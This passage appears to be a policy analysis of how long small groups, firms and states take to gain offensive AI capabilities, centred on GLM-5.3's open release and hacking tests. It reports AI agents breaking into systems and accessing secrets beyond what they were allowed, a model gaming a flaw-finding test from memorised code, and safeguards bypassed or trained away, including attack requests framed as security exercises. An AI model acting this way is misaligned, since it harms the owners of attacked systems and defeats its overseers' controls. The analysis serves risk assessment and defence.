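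A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip, neither of which is subject to export controls, could handle most of the estimated ranges. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns well, because his simulation measured the computing work and not whether victims would believe the results. In one of the separate experiments he cites on that question, models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

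Lowering compute limits enough to stop such campaigns would be impractical because it would also block ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured five of these uses, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and each took more computing power than any of the attacks.

Compute controls could still limit attacks that cause more harm when the attacker runs more copies of a model, such as mass surveillance or large drone swarms. But Puri points out that harm does not always grow with computing power. Someone designing a pathogen, for example, might need very little of it.

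### What a group still lacks after the download

Some crimes need little beyond a model and a list of targets. A fraudster with a voice-cloning model still has to find victims and move the money, but criminals were doing both before AI.

Hacking a real network usually takes more than AISI's simulated attacks do. Those start with access to a network that has no active defenders, but a real group has to break in and avoid being noticed. Its model also has to complete the attack, and GLM-5.2 usually stalled partway through. Other kinds of attack may take fewer steps. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

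Making biological weapons requires materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which can be downloaded. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether AI models could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They asked 153 novices to carry out a series of biology procedures, giving one group access to AI models and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

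Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few for a firm conclusion. By a standard calculation of the 95 per cent interval, AI help could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. Across the individual procedures, the trial's pooled estimate was that AI users succeeded about 1.4 times as often, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI having no effect. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but not a moderate one.

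The participants used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since caught up with that generation. Kimi K2.5 passed o3, a leading model of that period, on Epoch AI's general index in January 2026. The trial is therefore a better guide to what a small group could do with a downloaded model at the start of 2026 than to what such a group can do now. The trial also tested novices, so it can't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist with a laboratory.

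## What did the months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 show?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. It gave the model only to selected defenders. Around 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good at building such attacks. The window therefore lasted about 143 days for anyone who had to wait for an open-weight model. It is the best-documented window so far, because both companies announced their plans and several organisations have tested GLM-5.3.

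### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The company did not expect this advantage to last, and wrote on the first day that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The defensive programme began with the announcement, so the time to decide on a defence, d in the inequality d + L ≤ W, was close to zero.

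Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Finding a flaw protects nobody until a developer has written a fix and users have installed it, and the total doesn't show how often that happened in time.

Many flaws certainly remained in August. Z.ai said its GLM models had found 2,436 of them in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). They included some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The total is Z.ai's own count, and Glasswing's participants may already have reported some of the same flaws. But Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws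 and found exploitable ones in a browser, wireless and graphics drivers, and network device software.

Most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when the AI hosting company Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's older GLM-5.2. The article also reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws from 14 August. Projects that relied on that offer had a two-week head start over attackers, compared with nearly five months for Glasswing's participants.

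Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos Preview, often more cheaply. The security company Aisle claimed that its AI agents did better than Mythos in several tests. If that is right, Glasswing's participants had a smaller advantage over other defenders than the restriction implies, and skilled attackers may also have needed Mythos less.

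### How Z.ai caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and became the second model to complete one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated multi-stage attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the two companies were developing similar abilities in parallel.

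Open-weight developers were further behind. In June their best model, GLM-5.2, only matched Anthropic's February model at hacking in CAISI's tests, and Kimi K3 was somewhat better in July. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 instead of training a new model from scratch, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai credited the improvement to extra post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The tasks included finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. This method doesn't depend on another company's model, so Anthropic's safeguards could not have prevented it.

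Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3 but is much worse at building exploits, so a regulator who judged the risk of exploits by model size would have been more worried about the less capable model.

| Who | When they had comparable ability | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's participants | 7 April | 0 |
| OpenAI | April, with GPT-5.5 | 23 at most |
| Z.ai | By 14 August | 129 at most |
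| Anyone able to run GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 |

Anthropic had Mythos Preview before it announced the model, so each wait was really somewhat longer. The table has no row for states because governments don't announce such things. The Chinese government could have asked Z.ai for the model before the public got it, and a state with its own skilled hackers would have needed it less.

Z.ai added the last two weeks of the window by holding back the weights while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, it gave early access only to selected security partners. The release should have come within a few days of 28 August, two weeks after 14 August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* confirms that it came in August after a two-week delay. The delay made up about a tenth of the window.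 Z.ai acknowledged that after publication it could not control how people changed or used the model.

It is unclear how much of the other 129 days came from compute controls. If the extra training took a lot of compute, a chip shortage may have delayed GLM-5.3 by weeks or months. If it took little, most of the wait came from Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview private and from the time Z.ai needed to develop its training tasks. Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 quickly, which makes a long delay from chip shortages at this stage less likely, though a shortage could have slowed the earlier work on the base model.

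### How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview

In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, which is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview.

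Anthropic compared the two models directly on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which treats each attempt as independent, runs from six points in Mythos Preview's favour to three points in GLM-5.3's, so the difference could be due to chance.

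The second test, Anthropic's own, required a model to take control of a program's execution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but GLM-5.3 had reached a level that earlier models had not. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash all scored zero.

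Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports regulation of AI, so it benefits if people regard a free Chinese model as dangerous. A close match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model. Outsiders can download GLM-5.3 to check Anthropic's results for it, but they can't do the same for Mythos Preview.

Other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, though they compared it less directly with Mythos Preview. The security research company Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as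 its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the leading models of April but not with those of the autumn.

Irregular also found a problem with tests that use open-source code. Its researchers had added flaws to public programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that has memorised the original program can find an added flaw by comparing the two versions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also did this, so the problem may inflate every model's score without favouring GLM-5.3. It matters less for ExploitBench, which gives the model the flaw at the start.

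Z.ai's safeguards did little to limit who could use these abilities. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. The unaltered model refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests. The two-week delay therefore looks more valuable as extra time for defenders than as a chance to improve safeguards.

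### Why a published fix can help an attacker

Developers of open-source software work in public, so the code that fixes a flaw often appears online before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. This used to take a skilled person a long time, so few attackers managed it before the update arrived.

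Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six, in as little as 12 hours. Each time, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

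The fixes alone were not enough because Firefox has several layers of protection. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder until someone finds another flaw to replace it.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment and try different approaches. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for ten attacks but probably not for all the preparation. However, an attacker could skip some of the research, and if someone published a working set-up, others would avoid most of the expense.

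None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the requests. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, and a real attacker could describe it the same way.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November, might be better at this kind of work.

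Chrome users who put off updates are already easier targets. In tests, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

Both browsers now ship updates every week. Suppose their developers publish fixes evenly through the week and include each one in the next release. An attacker who needs two days can finish before users receive the fix in about 71% of cases. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the share rises to about 93%. The gap between publishing a fix and users receiving it is often longer than this, because a fix may go into a test version first and some users update late.

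*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws over the following months. The Firefox experiment shows one way they could. It also complicates the case for Glasswing, because each public fix for a flaw that defenders find gives attackers a clue to that flaw. Finding 10,000 flaws is therefore much more useful if developers can deliver the fixes quickly.

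Developers can shorten the patch gap without waiting for better AI. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until the update is ready and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Keeping source code secret is less reliable because AI models are getting better at reconstructing code from compiled programs. Anthropic has already shown that Mythos could do this to read fixes for Windows.

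### The disclosures of October 2026

In October, developers and security researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". The affected software included GitLab, which companies use to store and develop code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

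Disclosures can rise without a rise in attacks. Lambert's best guess is that more people and money had gone into finding and fixing flaws, which would by itself produce more disclosures. Finders usually keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, so some October disclosures may have come from work that began before GLM-5.3 existed. Others may have come from people who used GLM-5.3 or other models. The number of disclosures alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

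The evidence of harm is also hard to interpret. At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security breach. Lambert doesn't attribute it to an AI model, and he notes that hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before such models existed. The role of open AI tools is better documented in an attack on Taiwan's government that the security company Dream reported in August. The attackers used open-source AI agents, but they did so before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

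### Would an open Mythos Preview have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious damage. He expected open models to cause more incidents, but saw this as a faster version of an existing problem rather than a new kind of disaster.

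Others had expected much worse. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in almost all software. Anthropic said more cautiously that the consequences "could be severe".

Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October. He stood by most of his argument but was nervous about it and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies build and maintain software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still doubted that the result would be a disaster, partly because an exploit is only one stage of an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit, for example, still has to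 get people to visit the web page.

The comparison with April is imperfect because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview. If attackers had got Mythos Preview on the first day, their targets would have been less prepared. A quiet September could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the defenders' head start worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn to use a new tool and for victims to notice the attacks.

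However, the head start can explain the absence of a disaster only if the defenders' work removed most of the danger. The flaws that Z.ai and Anthropic found with GLM-5.3, and its success against six versions of Firefox, suggest that plenty of danger remained. Two months after the release, attackers had a comparable model and many possible targets. This strained defenders but caused no known collapse of public services. That outcome is moderate evidence against the most severe predictions. It is weaker evidence that the outcome is "fine", because attacks that use these flaws may come later.

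Researchers could help separate the two explanations by running GLM-5.3 against important programs as they stood on 7 April and against the versions in use on 28 August. If it can break into far fewer of the August versions, the months between gave defenders time to remove real opportunities for attack. If the numbers are similar, defenders either used the time badly or needed much more of it.

The answer would apply only to hacking, where a developer can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Five months would help defenders much less in a field where they have to build factories or fill warehouses. The length of one window also doesn't predict how long the next will last. Z.ai chose to train its model to hack and then to publish it. If it had decided against either, small groups might have waited months longer for the same ability.

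## Can the windows be judged separately if one actor can release a model to everyone?

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, small groups everywhere gained access to its hacking ability on the same day, without having become richer or better at training models. If one company's decision can do this, a government can't forecast the window for small groups without first forecasting what firms will release.

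Suppose firm j gets a capability T_j days after it first appears anywhere, and then keeps the weights private for r_j days. Everyone else can copy them on the earliest date that any firm allows:

T_copy = min over all firms of (T_j + r_j)

For Z.ai, T_j was at most 129 days and r_j was 14 days. If a firm never publishes, its r_j is infinite unless someone leaks or steals the weights. The minimum covers every firm in every country, so 99 cautious developers give no protection if a hundredth publishes.

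### Three scenarios for one group

A well-funded small group with $1 million could train its own model after 4.8 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, according to the earlier waiting-time formula. If every company selling access to a closed model refused to serve the group, its window would depend only on T_train and T_copy.

| Scenario | T_train | T_copy | Window | Effect of doubling the price of compute |
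|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release continues | 4.8 years | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| Release stops, but weights may leak | 4.8 years | Even chance by 2.7 years | Anything up to 4.8 years, with a median of 2.7 | Up to 6 months, but only if nothing leaks first |
| Weights stay secure | 4.8 years | Never | 4.8 years | Adds about 6 months |

The five months in the first scenario come from GLM-5.3. In the second, suppose five firms have the capability and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of losing its weights to the public. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. The cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent after 2.7 years, and the chance that nothing leaks for the full 4.8 years is only 29 per cent. With ten firms, the cumulative chance would reach 50 per cent after 1.4 years. The 5 per cent is invented, and one flaw in shared software could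 expose several firms at once, but the calculation shows that each firm that catches up shortens the expected wait for small groups, even if it never intends to release its weights.

The price of compute matters much to the group only in the third scenario. The 4.8 years may also be too short in that scenario, because the fastest estimates of catch-up progress include models that learned from other models' outputs, and a group in a world without open weights would have less to learn from.

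### Leaks

The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

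The LLaMA leak gained the public little time, because Meta published the weights of Llama 2 less than five months later. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed version of an older model online. Both leaks came from outsiders who already had a legitimate copy of the weights. Customers who can use a model only over the internet have no copy to leak, so the LLaMA case is a poor guide to how likely today's closed models are to leak.

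### Theft, and why a state might keep what it steals

The security a company needs to prevent theft of its model depends on the thief. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of protection. The second level should stop a professional hacker with about $10,000, and the third a criminal syndicate with about $1 million. The fourth should stop the ordinary operations of leading cyber powers. The fifth is meant to stop a state's highest-priority operations, which have budgets of up to $1 billion. The report concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that companies would probably need government help to reach it.

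A developer can therefore keep its weights from small groups for years even if a determined state steals them. Anthropic described its own position in roughly these terms in May 2025, when it adopted protections with Claude Opus 4 that were meant for criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states.

Developers have had serious lapses since then. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys, which someone stealing weights would also want. A state that stole weights would have no reason to announce it, and the victim might never find out, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence of good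 security.

If a state steals a model, other actors won't necessarily get it sooner, because the state has reasons to keep the weights secret. Publishing them would give the same model to the state's rivals and to criminals who might attack its own companies. It would also reveal the theft, since the developer could compare the published files with its own. China's Ministry of Commerce publicly warned in October 2026 that technology for generating malicious code could endanger national and common security if non-state actors got it.

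A state might still pass a stolen model to a favoured hacking group or a domestic company. The company could train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish the result, which would be harder to trace than a copy of the stolen file. Small groups would eventually benefit from the theft, but only after the company had trained its model and chosen to release it.

Criminals have less reason to keep a stolen model to themselves. After hackers broke into the image-generation company NovelAI in October 2022, its models soon circulated on file-sharing networks.

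### Do chip controls on China also delay small groups?

Supporters of chip controls can use the dependence between windows to argue for the controls. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If the controls slow those companies, T_j rises, and small groups wait longer for weights even though no chip rule applies to them.

The argument is sound, but the indirect delay it describes can only be short. A small group takes weights from whichever firm publishes first. On Raschka's general index, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Even if controls held Chinese developers back by a year, an American developer would publish a comparable model about three months after the Chinese one would have appeared. The indirect delay is therefore the shorter of the delay to Chinese firms and the gap to the next publisher. That gap might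 grow if American developers learned less from Chinese models or felt less pressure to compete with them.

The lags seen so far set a second limit. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, two months more than GLM-5.2 in July. The controls can't have delayed Chinese companies by more than such a lag, unless those companies would otherwise have been in the lead. Some of the lag must have other causes, such as American companies' larger budgets and the time it takes to copy a new method.

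Chinese developers seem to be short of compute. The most compute-intensive Chinese models had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by 20 October 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, used 25 times as many. Even so, Chinese developers have trailed by only months.

Controls may also make Chinese firms more willing to publish their model weights, which would lower r_j while raising T_j. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let them run the model on their own chips. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open release has worked well for China under American restrictions, partly because models can be distributed abroad without an export licence. Nobody has measured how many companies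 would have kept their weights private with more chips, so the net effect on small groups could be close to zero.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a test of the indirect argument. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in overseas data centres. If the argument is right, the lag of the best open-weight model from any country should lengthen during 2027. A longer lag for Chinese models alone would not delay small groups, because they would download models from other countries.

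### Why companies publish weights

Companies need a reason to give away a model that cost millions of dollars to make. ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese developers were behind the American leaders, and by publishing their weights they gave up revenue but gained trust, users and a recognisable brand. By mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, according to National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

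Governments have their own reasons to encourage open release. Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched as Japan's largest model with some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3, and Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire sees this as a source of influence for Beijing. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China goes further, calling open release a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It says China has begun to make money from this strategy.

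The commercial explanation fits the companies' behaviour better. If Beijing were directing releases, the companies would probably act alike. But Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba kept its best model private shortly before DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs in the spring, and attributes the difference to company strategy. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A company that publishes to win customers may stop once it has them, and small groups would then wait longer even if no government acted. A state that wants influence might keep paying for releases after they stopped making commercial sense.

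### What Washington can restrict

The US government can quickly cut off access to a closed American model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to get export licences before letting any foreign person use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable came back on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. An order like this can delay T_access for nearly everyone abroad.

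Washington has no such power over a file that people have already downloaded. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that officials were again considering a ban, and that downloads could make one nearly impossible to enforce. In August the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not go through its new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By November, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, the administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites.

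Disclosure might reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading Qwen at home. Even a complete ban would mostly affect people who obey the law.

The House report also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, which would help the businesses that now rely on the Chinese ones. It would also add another publisher to the formula for T_copy, and if the American models became better than the Chinese ones, small groups would get new capabilities sooner. The US government could reduce this effect by testing models for dangerous abilities before developers publish them.

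Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that the administration accepted Fable 5 because of its classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Leicht adds that this approach can't work for open models because users can train such protections away. Kumari reports that several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days of its release, so many users would not have to do this work themselves.

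Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ability, so that a developer could release a useful model that can't, say, build exploits. If that worked, and users couldn't easily train the skill back in, an open release would no longer close every window at once. Hacking is a difficult first case because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

### What Beijing has proposed

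China's government has more direct control over r_j, because it can stop a Chinese company before the weights leave the country. Over the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica discusses. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

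- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure, which could be overall performance, a specialised skill or even how many people use it

ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model had met the first test and only four, including Kimi K3, had met the second. GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits but has only a third of the parameters needed. The third test might cover it, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. Another entry would require licences for some technology that helps find software flaws, and a further one would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code.

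As it stands, the proposal would change little for small groups. The ministry said that companies publishing their technology openly would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied, and that it did not plan to control anything already public. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week, according to a state-media account cited in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

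The consultation ended on 15 November, and two days later the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the list as a draft. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the list becomes final. In the short term, the draft could therefore bring some releases forward.

The rules matter more as a power Beijing could use later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply when it wants to. If officials began refusing licences, r_j would become infinite for every Chinese firm at once. Small groups would then wait about three months longer, until an American developer caught up. Delaying them by years would require the United States, China and every other country with a capable developer to restrict publication, and those developers to prevent leaks.

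### Running a million copies

Once a model's weights are published, states, firms and small groups all have the same weights, but they can't all run them on the same scale. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at four bits each. One copy would fit on eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A million copies would need eight million H100s, more than the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress credits to China for 2026.

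The next table compares three actors that hold the model. It assumes that a rented H100 costs $2 an hour and that a state uses a tenth of China's supply for one purpose. A copy-day is one copy of the model running for a day.

| Actor | Copies at once | Copy-days in a year | Time for a job of 10,000 copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group with $10,000 | 1, for 26 days | 26 | Can't afford it |
| Firm renting 750 H100s | 93 | 34,000 | 3 to 4 months |
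| State with 460,000 H100-equivalents | 57,500 | 21 million | About 4 hours |

Each copy can work on several requests at once, which would raise the figures in all three rows. The last column also assumes that the job divides perfectly among the copies. That is roughly true of searching thousands of programs for flaws or reading millions of intercepted messages, but much less true of one long attack in which each step depends on the last.

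This is a sound reason to judge the windows separately even when T_copy is the same for everyone. A government with tens of thousands of copies could monitor a whole population or look for weaknesses in every company in a rival country, while a small group with the same weights would have to choose a few targets. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments monitor large-scale deployments as well as test large models, because the most severe risks may come from the most capable models and their large-scale use.

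Running a model at scale has its own window, however, which closes as the price of running the model falls. The 10,000 copy-days would cost about $3.8 million today, or 384 times the small group's budget. If the price fell fivefold to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for a given level of performance, the group could afford the job in 2.6 to 3.7 years. A group that hijacked other people's cloud accounts could do it sooner. Chip controls add almost nothing to this delay, because the group's main obstacle is money.

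Scale hardly matters for some kinds of harm, including Puri's example of designing a pathogen. The same is true of software exploits, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, because an attacker can reuse them against any number of victims without running the model again. For these threats, the date that matters is when the weights become public, which is the same for states, firms and small groups.

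Compute controls are still most effective against states and firms that can download a good model but can't buy many chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the November 2026 rule covers companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. An Iranian company could have downloaded GLM-5.3 on the day it came out. But to run more than about 93 copies in a foreign data centre, the company would need a supplier that has an American licence or is willing to break the rule.

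## Which defences have to be ready first, and against whom?

Once a government has a rough estimate of each window, it can work out which defences it has to start early. The decision time d and the lead time L must together fit into the window W. Subtracting the lead time from the window gives the defence's slack:

S = W − L

Slack is the longest a government can wait after a capability appears and still have the defence ready. If the window lasts five months and the defence takes three, the government has two months to decide. If the defence takes a year, the slack is minus seven months, so work has to start seven months before the capability appears, and a government that waits for proof of the danger will be late.

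The defence against a later threat should sometimes come first, because some threats do far more harm than others. Suppose an agency has to prepare for a new kind of fraud and a new kind of pathogen, but can only work on one at a time. Criminals will have the fraud tools in five months, and the defence takes six months to prepare. The pathogen tools will spread in 12 months, and the defence takes 24. Each month without a defence adds one unit of expected harm (the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage) for fraud and ten for the pathogen.

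| Order of work | Months exposed to fraud | Months exposed to the pathogen | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud first | 1 | 18 | 181 |
| Pathogen first | 25 | 12 | 145 |

The agency should start with the defence against the pathogen, even though the fraud window closes seven months earlier. Fraud should come first only if the pathogen would do less than four times as much harm per month as fraud. Real governments can often work on both at once, because different people patch software and screen DNA. They still have to choose when two defences need the same money or agency.

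### Estimates of slack

The next table applies the rule to each class of actor. The windows come from the measurements in earlier sections, and several of the lead times are only lower limits.

| Actor | Likely threat | Window | Defence | Lead time | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Attacks on flaws with a published fix | 2 days or less | Installing the fix | At least 43 days | −41 days or worse |
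| Small group | Attacks on unknown flaws | 143 days | Finding and fixing the flaws, then updating | More than 43 days | Less than 100 days |
| Small group | An engineered pathogen | 4 to 8 months, if biology follows the general open-weight lag | DNA-synthesis screening | 11 months for some American buyers, unknown for the rest | −3 to −7 months at best |
| Firm | Releasing a dangerous model | 129 days at most | Audits | A year or more, judging by a bill on DNA suppliers | −8 months or worse |
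| Firm | Releasing a dangerous model | 129 days at most | Incident reporting and liability | Unknown | Unknown |
| State | Stealing a new model | None | Weight security | Years | Minus the whole lead time |
| State | Secretly building frontier models | About 3 years | Verification of an agreement | Unknown | Unknown |
| State | A bid for military dominance | About 3 years | Deterrence | None, on a disputed view | Up to 3 years |

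### Small groups: software updates and DNA orders

The 43 days come from a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. In the same study, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists because attackers are known to be using them, down from 38 per cent the year before. The lead time runs until most of those at risk are protected, so 43 days underestimates it.

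GLM-5.3 took two days or less to turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack. If it could do the same with the software these organisations run, a typical organisation would be exposed for about six weeks after each fix. Organisations can prepare beforehand to install fixes faster.

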